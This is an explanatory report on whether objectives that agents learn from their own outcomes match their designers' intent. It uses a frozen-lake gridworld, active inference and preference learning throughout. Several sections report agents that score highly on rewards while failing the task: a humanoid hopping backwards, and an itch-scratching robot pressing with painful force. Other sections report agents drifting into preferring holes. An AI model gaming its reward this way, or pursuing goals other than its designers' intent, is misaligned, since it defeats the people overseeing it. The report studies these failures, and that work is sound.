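# Whether objectives an agent infers from its own outcomes match what its designer intended

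## What would it mean for a learned objective to match what the designer intended?

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) simulated an agent on a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. They gave the agent no goal. In one set of runs, it kept falling into the hole and came to prefer holes.

An agent here is a program that repeatedly picks an action and observes what follows. Its objective is whatever its choices aim at. Usually a person supplies the objective by writing a rule for scoring the agent's steps, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly, which is called reinforcement learning. But some agents infer an objective from evidence, either from a record of how someone else behaved or, like the agent on the lake, from what keeps happening to them. An objective inferred this way may not be the one the designer intended.

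The designer's intent is how the people who build an agent would rank its possible behaviours, including in situations they did not foresee. Someone who wants a Frisbee fetched from a frozen lake would presumably rank fetching it first, wandering about on the ice second and falling in last, and would keep that ranking for a lake of any other shape.

### States, policies and rewards

The lake is a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. Number the squares 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. The agent starts on square 1. The Frisbee lies on square 6 and the hole on square 8, or the other way round. Researchers usually describe such a world as a Markov decision process, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build from these parts:

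- States. A state describes the situation at one moment: which square the agent is on, and whether it has the Frisbee, is in the hole, or neither.
- Actions. Here they are left, right, up and down.
- Transition probabilities. For each state and action, these give the chance of each possible next state. From square 4, moving right leads to 5, down to 7 and up to 1, while moving left runs into the edge and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that reaches square 6 or 8 stays there.
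- A starting state, or a probability for each possible one.
- A reward function. This is a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. A designer might give 100 for the step that reaches the Frisbee and 0 for every other step.
- A discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. It shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

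The agent's objective is to collect a high discounted total reward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where R₀ is the reward for the first step. If γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the Frisbee in three moves, the fewest possible, collects 0.9² × 100 = 81. An agent that takes five moves collects 0.9⁴ × 100, or about 66, so discounting makes the shorter route better.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Writers on active inference, the theory behind the hole-seeking agent, often use the word for a planned sequence of moves instead. The agent can still move on seven of the nine squares, with four choices on each, so the lake allows 4⁷ = 16,384 policies, not counting those that choose at random. A reward function ranks these policies by giving each an expected total, and the ranking matters more than the totals themselves.

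### Where an objective can come from

A designer can write the objective down, which takes one line for the lake task. On harder tasks, writing it down goes wrong often enough that people have looked for alternatives.

The way designers arrive at their rewards is one sign of trouble. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gathered accounts from researchers behind eight publications and reports that all eight had used some form of trial and error, revising the reward until the agent drove satisfactorily. Tuning a reward this way tests it only on the roads where the tuning took place.

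Experts also cannot reliably spot a bad reward by reading it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a 4×4 gridworld, in which an agent has to find food but cannot eat while thirsty. When the practitioners saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with an expert's preferences, the average rose to 93%. The sample was small, but the participants used reinforcement learning in their jobs or research, and the environment was simple.

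Language models now write many reward functions, but these can still fail to match what the designer intended. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions from two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. It found that 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's let the agent score highly while failing the task. A larger share (21.2% and 12.6%, respectively) gave the agent no useful signal to learn from.

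*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, distinguishes between the reward used to train an agent and the fitness the designer uses to judge it, since the best reward for learning may look quite unlike what the designer cares about. But the benchmark's fitness is also a written rule, and it can miss what the designer intended. On simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, yet two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so the exact ratings carry little weight. But the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. Hopping backwards is clearly not what anyone meant by walking. In another task, a robot that scored well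 at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

An agent can instead infer an objective from someone else's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the agent searches for a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's recorded behaviour. People can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well involves, and demonstrations contain some of that unwritten knowledge.

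An agent can also infer an objective from its own outcomes. Sajid and colleagues suggest this for cases where preferences change over time, where outcomes are hard to tell apart, or where the designer lacks knowledge of the domain. In active inference, the objective is a probability distribution over outcomes, called prior preferences, that gives higher probability to the outcomes the agent prefers and acts to bring about. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) point to some methods that learn this distribution from expert data and others that let the agent form it by interacting with its environment, with no external reward.

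A demonstration is evidence of what a person wants, because the person chose it. An agent's own outcomes depend on its surroundings and early actions, so they are evidence of what the designer wants only if the designer has arranged those conditions carefully.

### How close is a match?

Suppose an agent has acquired an objective, by whatever route. Comparing it with the intended one number by number is no help. Paying 1 for the Frisbee instead of 100 changes every total and leaves every ranking alone. In the other direction, Skalse and Abate note that a very small reward function and its negative are almost equal as numbers, yet order the policies in opposite ways. What counts is what each objective implies for behaviour, and here one can ask for more or less:

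- the same behaviour in training;
- the same best policy in new environments;
- the same ranking of all policies, in new environments as well as old ones.

Matching behaviour in training is the easiest kind of match to check, but it does not imply that the objectives share a best policy elsewhere. Suppose the Frisbee stays on square 6 throughout training, and one agent's objective is "reach the Frisbee" while another's is "reach square 6". Both walk to square 6 in three moves. If the Frisbee and the hole then swap places and both agents see the new layout, the first goes to square 8 and picks up the Frisbee, while the second goes to square 6 and falls into the hole.

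More training on the old lake would not have exposed the difference between the two objectives. As long as the Frisbee was on square 6, every policy earned the same total under both, so they ranked all 16,384 policies identically. A strong match therefore requires the full ranking to hold across environments. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for the three models of behaviour most common in IRL, even complete knowledge of how a demonstrator acts in one environment does not guarantee a reward function with the right best policy once the transition probabilities change.

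Two objectives can also share a best policy but rank the other policies differently. For example, one reward might give 100 for reaching the Frisbee and nothing for falling into the hole, while another also subtracts 100 for the hole. The best policy under both is to take a shortest route to the Frisbee. When Sajid and colleagues tried both versions on the stationary lake, active-inference agents averaged 99.50 out of a possible 100 without the penalty and 99.52 with it. Those scores make the two objectives look identical. But if a wall around the Frisbee made it unreachable, an agent with no penalty would have no reason to avoid the hole.

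Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which a reward function gives a safe trip 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If a way of driving ends safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time, its expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the total for staying parked. With these numbers, driving scores higher than parking for any crash risk below one in six. Most people would rather stay parked than take a one in ten risk of crashing. The reward function matches their preferences in ranking a safe trip best and a certain crash worst, and differs only when a safe trip can't be guaranteed.

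Their measure of agreement compares how a person and a reward function order each pair of options. For example, four options make six pairs. If the person and the reward function order five pairs the same way and one the opposite way, with no ties, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement and −1 is complete reversal. The score needs only a person's ranking of some behaviours, with no "true" reward function to compare against, but it covers only the behaviours someone has ranked. In their gridworld, scores from 12 sample runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. This is encouraging for gridworlds, though they warn that samples from one region of a task can miss disagreement in another.

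The designer's ranking is somewhat imprecise. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The strongest kind of match is therefore best read as an ideal in which the learned objective agrees with the designer wherever the designer has a settled view.

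To match what the designer intended, a learned objective has to rank the agent's behaviour as the designer would, but it need not copy the user's preferences. Murray-Smith and colleagues give the example of teaching, where learning often involves short-term suffering for a longer-term payoff. A tutoring program that adopted its student's momentary preferences would let the student skip the exercises. A designer may well rank an agent higher for wanting something the user does not want just now.

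### Two gaps

There are two separate ways for an inferred objective to be off.

The inference gap is the difference between the objective inferred from behaviour and the one that produced it. The intent gap is the difference between the objective an agent acts on and the one its designer intended. These terms are not standard in the literature, and this report uses them only to organise the evidence in the sections that follow. The distinction matters because research on inference tends to measure the inference gap, while designers mostly care about the intent gap, and closing one does not close the other.

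If an observer watches the hole-seeking agent and correctly concludes that it prefers holes, the inference gap is zero. But if the observer then builds a second agent with the same preference, that agent will end up in the hole even though its objective was inferred correctly. Similarly, a car that learns from a reckless driver will copy the recklessness more closely the more accurately it infers the driver's objective.

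In the reverse case, the agent pursues the Frisbee, but an observer who only ever sees the agent walk to square 6 records its objective as "reach square 6". The observer's account is wrong even though the agent has no intent gap. When the Frisbee moves, anyone relying on that account will mispredict where the agent goes, and another agent trained to follow it will still head for square 6.

An agent that infers preferences from its own outcomes does not fit this scheme well. Its early falls into holes were not caused by a liking for holes, so when it concludes from them that it likes holes, the conclusion is at first false. It becomes true once the agent acts on it. Sajid and colleagues count such an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to them, whatever reward the environment offers. By that standard, an agent that keeps seeking out holes in the lake has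 succeeded. The designer wanted it to get the Frisbee, but the agent's own learning gives it no reason to do so.

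## How can an agent form preferences from its own outcomes?

The hole-seeking agent combined a method for choosing plans with a rule for counting outcomes. The method comes from active inference, which began in the late 2000s as a theory of the human brain (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022, *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents*). Researchers have since used active inference to build simulated agents and robots.

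An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden states, which it cannot see, produce the outcomes it observes. On the frozen lake, a hidden state combines the agent's square with the Frisbee's location (square 6 or square 8), which makes 9 × 2 = 18 hidden states. At each step the agent observes its grid position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. It uses these observations to infer which hidden states are likely.

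Updating beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule usually takes too much computation, so the agent instead adjusts its beliefs to minimise a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never lower than the agent's surprise, which is large when the agent observes something improbable under its model. Minimising free energy therefore tends to produce a model that predicts well.

The agent's goals are encoded in a second probability distribution, the prior preferences P(o), where o is an outcome. When the agent plans, it treats its preferred outcomes as those it should expect to observe, and looks for actions that would confirm this expectation. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) compare such an agent to a crooked scientist who looks for evidence to support a hypothesis chosen in advance.

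In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, whereas in active inference a score is just another observation, and the agent's own preferences determine how much it wants that score. The mathematics allows an agent to prefer negative scores.

### Choosing a plan

The agent gives each plan π a number, its expected free energy, and favours plans for which the number is low:

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of log P(o))

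The first term measures how much the agent would learn from the plan, about the hidden states or about its model of the world. The second measures how well the outcomes it predicts would satisfy its preferences. If a plan has several steps, the agent adds up the values for each one. It picks a plan with probability proportional to exp(−G(π)/β), where β sets how random the choice is. With a small β, the agent picks the best-scoring plan almost every time.

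The log preference, log P(o), plays the role of reward in reinforcement learning. A designer who already has a utility U(o) for each outcome can turn it into a preference by setting P(o) proportional to exp(U(o)). Sajid and colleagues gave the Frisbee a utility of 4 and the hole −4 in their main simulations. If a neutral outcome has utility 0, the preferences are about 98.2% for the Frisbee, 1.8% for neutral and 0.03% for the hole. The log preferences for the Frisbee and the hole differ by 8 nats (natural-log units), so the agent treats the Frisbee as e⁸, or roughly 3,000, times as probable as the hole.

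Suppose the agent is on square 5 with one move left, and it thinks the Frisbee is equally likely to be on square 6 or square 8, both of which are next to it. Stepping onto square 6 gives an even chance of the Frisbee (log preference −0.02) or the hole (−8.02), for an average log preference of −4.02. Stepping back to square 4 gives a neutral outcome for certain, also with a log preference of −4.02, so the two moves are equal on preferences alone. But stepping onto square 6 would also reveal where the Frisbee is, which provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. G is therefore 3.33 for square 6 and 4.02 for square 4, and with β = 1 the agent is twice as likely to pick square 6. In the next episode, if nothing has moved, the agent already knows where the Frisbee is and chooses based only on its preferences.

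If P(o) is flat, so that the agent prefers every outcome equally, only curiosity guides its actions. Barp and colleagues point out that the agent then maximises expected information gain, as statisticians already do when they design experiments. On the lake, finding either the Frisbee or the hole reveals the location of the other, so the agent has no reason to look for one first and may find either.

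Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, split expected free energy another way, as risk plus ambiguity, minus two terms for what the agent would learn about its model. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Risk is how much the outcomes the agent predicts for a plan differ from those it prefers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

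This makes the objective a little different from reward. A reward maximiser tries to get its favourite outcome every time, while an agent that minimises risk tries to match its preferred distribution of outcomes. If its preferences are three-quarters holes and one-quarter Frisbees, its ideal future contains both in those proportions.

The risk term also makes it harder to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Torresan and colleagues gave agents a 3×3 grid with the goal in the far corner, four moves away, and tried several ways of specifying the preferences. When the preferences specified a definite square for each step of the route, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. When the preferences specified only the final goal, the agents succeeded less consistently because they sometimes rated plans that failed above plans that worked.

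A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the agent's preference distribution puts 0.92 on the goal square and 0.01 on each of the other eight. The agent is certain that a familiar route will keep it on non-goal squares for three moves and reach the goal on the fourth, so the route's total risk is 13.9 nats. With an unfamiliar four-move plan, the agent considers all nine squares equally likely after each move, and the total risk is 7.6 nats. This is lower because a vague prediction is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong square. The agent may therefore try the unfamiliar plan and miss the goal, although its preferences are exactly what the designer wrote.

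### Where the preferences come from

Everything so far takes P(o) as given, and usually a person writes it. Torresan and colleagues note that, in general, active-inference agents cannot learn what they should do, and that writing P(o) amounts to designing a reward function. Sajid and colleagues had suggested, more optimistically, that active inference avoids the problem of badly specified rewards by replacing rewards with prior beliefs. But a designer who writes those beliefs can get them wrong in all the ways one can get a reward wrong. Mazzaglia and colleagues survey the alternatives: preferred observations, preferred internal states, rewards borrowed from reinforcement learning, expert demonstrations, and the agent's own experience. They conclude that defining an artificial agent's preferences remains an unresolved problem for many practical uses.

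Learning preferences from experience is the only one of these options that needs no statement or example of what the designer wants. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions, which active-inference agents already use to learn about the world. For three possible outcomes, the distribution takes three positive numbers, one per outcome. *pymdp* (2022), a paper introducing a software library for active inference, explains these numbers as pseudocounts, which record how often the agent expects each outcome before seeing any data. The learning rules in *pymdp* cover how outcomes depend on hidden states, how one state leads to another and where an episode starts.

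Sajid and colleagues applied the same tool to the preferences. After observing outcomes, the agent updates the count cᵢ for each outcome i:

cᵢ ← cᵢ + α × (number of times outcome i occurred)

Here α is a learning rate, and with α = 1 every occurrence adds one. The agent's preference for outcome i is its share of the total count:

P(i) = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

where k is the number of possible outcomes. These are self-learned preferences, and no reward from the designer appears anywhere in the rule.

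The most developed version is Pepper, a preference-learning mechanism that Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) describe in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. The agent first learns a model of its world, and the researchers then freeze the model so that only the preferences can change. Learning runs in two loops:

- Within an episode, the agent observes, computes G for its candidate plans using its current preferences, acts, and stores what happened.
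- After the episode, it adds the stored outcomes to its counts. The new preferences then guide the next episode.

Agents often learn their world models on the same schedule. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes agents that infer, plan and act at every step but update their counts only when the episode ends. When an agent counts how often moving right from square 4 leads to square 5, it is estimating a fact about the lake, and more counting makes the estimate more accurate. But when it counts holes to find out whether it likes them, no preference exists beforehand for it to estimate.

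The designer still decides what the agent counts. An agent that counts scores will learn to prefer negative scores after repeatedly falling into the hole on square 8, and it will look for the hole even if the hole moves. If it counts grid positions instead, it will learn from the same falls to prefer square 8, whatever is there.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent counts three outcomes (goal, neutral and hole) and starts with a count of 1 for each, so that it prefers none of them. Suppose also that α = 1 and the agent observes only holes.

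| Hole outcomes so far | Counts (goal, neutral, hole) | Preference for the hole | Hole over goal, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2/4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 6 | 6/8 | ln 6 ≈ 1.8 |
| 2,980 | 1, 1, 2,981 | over 99.9% | ln 2,981 ≈ 8.0 |

After five holes, the agent prefers the hole to the goal by ln 6, about 1.8 nats. This is much weaker than the 8-nat preference Sajid and colleagues set by hand, which would take 2,980 holes in a row to build up, but it is enough to affect what the agent does. If one plan is certain to lead to the hole, another is certain to lead to the goal, and neither would teach the agent anything, then with β = 1 the agent picks the hole six times as often as the goal.

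All three methods of turning counts into log preferences favour the hole, but the strength of the preference depends on the method. The table uses the logarithm of the average preference. Averaging the logarithm over the whole Dirichlet distribution instead gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3 nats. Pepper uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random set of preferences from the Dirichlet distribution. With counts of 1, 1 and 6, a draw ranks the goal above the hole once in 64 times on average.

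An agent can observe the hole five times after falling in once, because it cannot get out. If it falls in on the third move of a 15-move episode, it observes the hole 13 times, and a single tally for the whole episode would grow by 13. On the lake, Sajid and colleagues let the agent learn separate preferences for each time step, which spreads those observations over many tallies. Even so, an outcome the agent cannot leave shows up in the record more often than one it passes through, whether or not that outcome is good.

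If the same agent starts with a count of 100 for the goal and 1 for each other outcome, it initially prefers the goal to the hole by ln 100, about 4.6 nats. After 99 hole outcomes it has no preference between them, and the hundredth makes it prefer the hole. With α = 10, ten hole outcomes would be enough to reverse the preference.

So a designer can put intent into the starting counts, and larger counts take more contrary experience to overturn. But someone had to decide that the goal deserved the 100, because the agent could not have learned that from anything it observed.

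### Early luck

The counts shape the agent's choices, and the choices produce the next outcomes to be counted. Pólya's urn is a standard probability model of this kind of feedback. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007) notes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that Pólya used the model for the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

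Let red balls stand for holes and black balls for Frisbees. The urn simplifies the preference-learning agent, but it matches the agent exactly if each episode ends in one of the two outcomes, the agent can get either at will, it has nothing left to learn, and β = 1. The probability of choosing the hole is then proportional to exp(log P(hole)) = P(hole), which is the hole's share of the count. The agent therefore chooses the hole with the same probability as drawing a red ball from the urn.

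The share of red balls settles at a random value in the long run. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One agent might end up seeking holes 90% of the time and an identical one 20% of the time purely by luck, an effect economists call lock-in.

Early draws have the largest effect. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the first outcome is a hole, the chance that most of the agent's future outcomes will be holes is 3 in 4. After five holes in a row, it is 63 in 64.

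The probability of a sequence of draws from the urn depends only on how many are red and how many are black, not on their order. Pemantle explains that the draws therefore look exactly like tosses of a biased coin whose bias was chosen at random before the first toss. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes the same equivalence in terms of prediction, with the urn's proportions matching what a Bayesian would forecast for a coin of unknown bias. For a real coin, the forecasts converge on a bias that already existed. The agent had no such bias, because its choices follow its own forecasts. Yet someone with only the record of its choices could not distinguish it from an agent that had liked holes to a fixed degree from the start.

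A head start changes the odds sharply. If the urn begins with 10 Frisbee balls and 1 hole ball, the chance that holes end up in the majority is 1 in 1,024, and with 100 Frisbee balls it is negligible. In the worked example, 100 hole outcomes still reversed the preference because the holes kept coming regardless of what the agent preferred. An agent that can reach the Frisbee will mostly do so, which reinforces the designer's choice, but if something blocks the way, the same counting rule weakens the preference.

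Real agents depart from the urn in both directions. With β = ½, a six-to-one ratio of counts becomes 36-to-one odds of choosing the hole, and feedback this strong eventually leaves the agent with only one outcome. An agent that always picks the lowest G and has nothing left to learn repeats whichever outcome got ahead first.

Exploration has the opposite effect. Pemantle describes an urn that adds a few balls of the opposite colour at each draw, along with those of the drawn colour. The share of each colour then always tends to one half, even when the urn adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour for every one of the other. So an agent that occasionally ignored its preferences and acted at random would, in principle, lose its early bias.

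Reaching an even split might take far too long in practice. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between hole and Frisbee in 5% of episodes, the expected distance from an even split shrinks only as n^(−0.05), where n is the number of episodes. Halving that distance takes about a million times as many episodes. An agent that seeks holes half the time also doesn't do what the designer of a Frisbee-fetching task intended.

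### Why count at all?

Sajid and colleagues, who proposed this rule, know that it can produce an agent that seeks holes. Their argument for it starts from animals, which must keep their temperature, food and water within certain limits and do so without anyone giving them rewards. In active inference, an organism acts to stay among the states that are normal for it. If an agent learns which outcomes it can reliably achieve and then prefers those, they argue, its preferences will suit its surroundings, since achievable outcomes "underwrite the agent's viability in that environment".

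Barp and colleagues build a similar idea into their definitions. They define an agent's preferences as the probabilities of future events given its past, before it settles on a decision, and its predictions as the probabilities of those events given the decision. Such an agent acts to make future events match what its past makes likely. If it learns its preferences by counting, it acts to make the future resemble the past.

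Preferring frequent outcomes may be a reasonable policy for an animal. Animals that stray too far from the conditions that keep them alive die, so any animal old enough to have a long record has spent nearly all of it in those conditions. What happens often is therefore some guide to what is good for the animal. But in the lake, an agent that falls into the hole starts the next episode on square 1, undamaged and with a larger count for holes, so how often something happened to it is no guide to what sustains it.

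Even if the filter worked and the agent reliably came to prefer what kept it going, its preferences need not match what its designer intended. Two designers could build the same lake and the same agent, with starting counts of 1, 1 and 1, one wanting the Frisbee fetched and the other wanting to know how deep the hole is. Any given history of outcomes is equally probable under either designer, because neither intention affects the agent or the lake. By Bayes' rule, the history is therefore no evidence about which designer built the agent. A million more episodes would only make the agent more confident in whatever it had come to prefer. The history can be evidence of the designer's intent only if that intent shaped the starting counts or the surroundings.

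The proponents accept much of this. In the frozen-lake paper, Sajid and colleagues say that "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable in an agent meant to maximise a reward specified in advance. In the Pepper paper, they compare learned preferences that conflict with objective goals to kleptomania, and acknowledge that removing the reward removes the designer's only clear way to set the agent's goals. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as in a self-driving car. They add that anyone who did use it there would have to establish precise preferences under supervision, which means a person would again specify what the agent should want.

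## What did gridworld agents come to prefer when no goal was specified?

The frozen lake is close to a fair test of what an agent will prefer when it is given no goal. Squares 6 and 8, which hold the Frisbee and the hole, are mirror images of each other across the diagonal from the starting corner. Each has three shortest routes from that corner, all three moves long, and an agent that steps onto either square cannot leave. An episode lasts at most 15 steps, and the agent scores 100 if it gets the Frisbee without falling into the hole. That score is the only thing about the lake that favors the Frisbee over the hole.

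### The lake with a goal and without one

Sajid and colleagues first tested agents that had a goal. They ran 200 simulations of 500 episodes each, always placing the Frisbee on square 6 and setting the agents' preferences by hand to 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole. The agents averaged 99.88 out of 100.

The missing 0.12 is about what the agent should lose by having to guess in the first episode. It knows that the Frisbee is on square 6 or square 8 but not which, so it should guess wrong half the time. If it never errs again, it will average 99.9 over 500 episodes. The same arithmetic works for a harder version, in which the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times without warning. Losing half an episode at the start and one at each swap makes 5.5 lost episodes out of 500, which predicts an average of 98.9, and the agents averaged 98.90.

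These agents perform about as well on the lake as an agent can, so if the same kind of agent ends up in the hole day after day, lack of skill is not the reason.

The researchers then made the preferences flat, so that the agent wanted every outcome equally and could not learn to do otherwise. These agents averaged 50.03 in the unchanging lake and 50.22 in the lake with swaps. They reached the Frisbee and the hole about equally often, as the symmetry of the lake would suggest. (In a separate comparison, with 100 agents and 100 episodes, flat preferences scored only 44.00. If the two squares were again equally likely, the agent ran out of time in about 12% of those episodes.)

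Some reinforcement learners also wander when they receive no reward. In the separate comparison, a Bayesian agent that tracked its own uncertainty scored an average of 39.94 without a reward, close to the active-inference agent's 44.00. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each move on each square, walked in a circle until time ran out and scored zero.

In another of these runs, the researchers penalised the hole but gave no reward for the Frisbee. All three kinds of agent stayed away from both squares for the full 15 moves. The active-inference agent didn't know which of the two squares was the hole, and it never found out because it visited neither. Specifying only what to avoid can therefore produce an agent that reliably avoids it but never does the task.

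### Letting the preferences form

None of those agents could change its preferences. In the next runs, Sajid and colleagues switched on one kind of learning at a time.

In the first 15 runs, the agents had no preferences and learned only which outcomes went with which squares. They explored efficiently. One plotted agent first moved along the top edge from square 1 to square 3, then down to square 6, where it got stuck. Over the next four episodes, it tried new routes instead of repeating that one. An agent that starts with that route will encounter whatever the designer happened to put on square 6, which matters a lot once the agent can form preferences.

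In the second set, the agents stopped learning about the lake and learned preferences, starting with a count of one for each outcome and adding to the counts over time. The researchers ran 10 simulations for each of two kinds of outcome. In one, the agent came across the hole first, kept falling into it and came to prefer it. In the other, the agent kept getting the Frisbee and came to prefer that. In both, the plotted preferences are strict at the fourth time step, the earliest an agent can be on square 6 or 8.

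Sajid and colleagues phrase the first agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In the program, this means only that one count grew and two others didn't.

In the third set, also of 10 simulations, the agents learned about the lake and formed preferences at the same time. At first every square was worth visiting, because the agent could learn something there. After five episodes it went straight to the hole. (The paper once describes the preference learned in this set as being for the goal, but its account of the behaviour says that the agent hid in holes, so this is probably a slip.)

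The third set is the most worrying of the three for a designer, because curiosity didn't protect the agent from its early accidents. A curious agent keeps looking and may find something better, but this agent's preference outweighed its curiosity before that could happen, and it then had no reason to continue.

These results don't show how often an agent left to itself would come to seek holes. The researchers chose to present two kinds of run, and the paper shows examples without reporting how results varied across the ten runs. Even if all ten agreed, that would be compatible with exceptions about a quarter of the time. The researchers describe their lake simulations as "purely an illustration of the conceptual premises", and they are right to, because the runs establish only that the counting rule can produce either preference.

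The symmetry of the lake suggests how often agents would come to prefer the hole. If agents with flat preferences find the Frisbee and the hole about half the time each, and each agent then sticks with what it found, roughly half will become hole-seekers. The Frisbee-seekers will score close to 100 and the hole-seekers close to 0, for an average of about 50. Agents that prefer nothing have the same average, so learning preferences would make each agent far more consistent without raising the average score.

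### Why the outcome met first wins

In the urn model, one early draw shifts the odds only to two to one. The first accident has a much larger effect in the lake, for two reasons.

The first is that the agent cannot leave the hole. Because it keeps a separate tally for each time step, a single fall raises the hole's count from 1 to 2 at every step the agent spends there. When the agent next plans, a plan that would put it in the hole for ten steps scores higher than one that would put it with the Frisbee for ten steps by ln 2 at each step, or 6.9 nats in all. With a learning rate of 1 and β = 1, the agent will favour the hole by about a thousand to one after one episode.

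The second reason is that finding the hole leaves the agent with no curiosity about the Frisbee. An agent that knows the lake's layout can infer the Frisbee's location from the hole's, so it may know where the Frisbee is and still never fetch it.

The agents in the third set took a few episodes to settle, presumably because they began with less knowledge of the lake and had more to explore. But each episode could still end only on the hole or the Frisbee, and every visit to the hole added only to the hole's tallies.

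Separate tallies for each step also make the agent's preferences depend on time, which the phrase "prefers holes" leaves out. Sajid and colleagues note that the agent learns to prefer safe ice for the first three steps and the favoured square only after that. Suppose an agent has walked to the hole in three moves in each of five episodes, and is then started on square 5, right beside the hole. Its tallies for steps 2 and 3 favour ice over the hole by six to one, because it has always been on ice at those steps. With β = 1 and nothing left to learn, it will favour, by 36 to one, a plan that stays on the ice for two more steps over one that goes straight into the hole.

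An agent that simply preferred holes would step in at once. The counts store something closer to a record of where the agent was at each time step. An observer who recorded its objective as "reach the hole" would have an inference gap without knowing it, because that objective and the stored record predict the same behaviour from the old starting square.

The published runs don't test whether the agents came to prefer the score or the square, and they test little else about how the learned preferences carry over. The researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole for agents with fixed preferences, but kept the objects in the same places for agents that learned their preferences. Swapping them for the learning agents too would have shown which one they preferred.

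### Pepper and the larger lake

An agent has little to prefer on a map of only nine squares. In 2021, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested Pepper on a larger lake of 16×16 squares, using 50 episodes and ten random seeds. They also compared five rates of map change, from no change during an episode to a change at every step.

A follow-up paper, *Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* (2022), reran Pepper alongside a newer rule. In that comparison, each episode lasted 100 steps and the agent planned 15 steps ahead. Crossing the lake between opposite corners takes 30 moves, so the agent's plans covered about half of that route.

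Pepper's preferences are also harder to interpret than those of the first agents. The first agents counted three outcomes with names like "hole", while this agent counts states in the internal code of its own world model, which the follow-up plots in 64 categories. The shading in the plot shows how strongly the agent prefers each category but not what the category stands for, so the researchers had to watch where the agent went to find out.

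To measure how much an agent explored, the follow-up compares its routes from different episodes using the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any position on either route to the nearest position on the other. If an agent on the small lake repeats its route exactly, the distance is 0. If it goes to square 6 along the top and right edges in one episode and to square 8 along the left and bottom edges in the next, the distance is 2 squares. The measure is simple, but a single stray excursion can produce a large value. It also doesn't measure whether the agent reached the goal.

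On the map that never changed, Pepper agents formed confident preferences and restricted their movement, going back to the same places. Changing the map kept them exploring, and they explored most at the 50% level, where the map changed halfway through the episode.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute the contrast to the agent's uncertainty about what it prefers, which disappears in a constant world but never quite does in a changing one. This explains why exploration rises, but not why it falls again when the map changes even more often. Perhaps when the map changes at every step, the agent can't form preferences for particular places and so comes to prefer whatever is common to every map. The follow-up also reports that at the highest level Pepper's preferences were bimodal, falling into two clusters, which a steady rise in exploration with change wouldn't predict either.

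The agents came to prefer neutral tiles, which were plain ice with neither a hole nor a goal. They could tell the kinds of tile apart, but they received no signal that one kind was better than another. The researchers also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a three-dimensional environment, where the agents came to prefer looking at grey walls.

These preferences seem less perverse than a preference for holes, but they probably have the same source. On the small lake, an agent spends most of its steps stuck on square 6 or 8, so the largest counts go to the Frisbee or the hole. On a big lake, it presumably spends most of its steps on ice, and indoors, walls fill much of its view. The same rule led agents to prefer holes, Frisbees, plain ice or grey walls, depending on which they encountered most. Studying such an agent's surroundings would therefore be a better way to predict its preferences than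 asking its designer.

Whether the drift matters depends on what the designer wanted. A robot that prefers to look at grey walls won't hurt anyone by doing so, but it also won't do much else.

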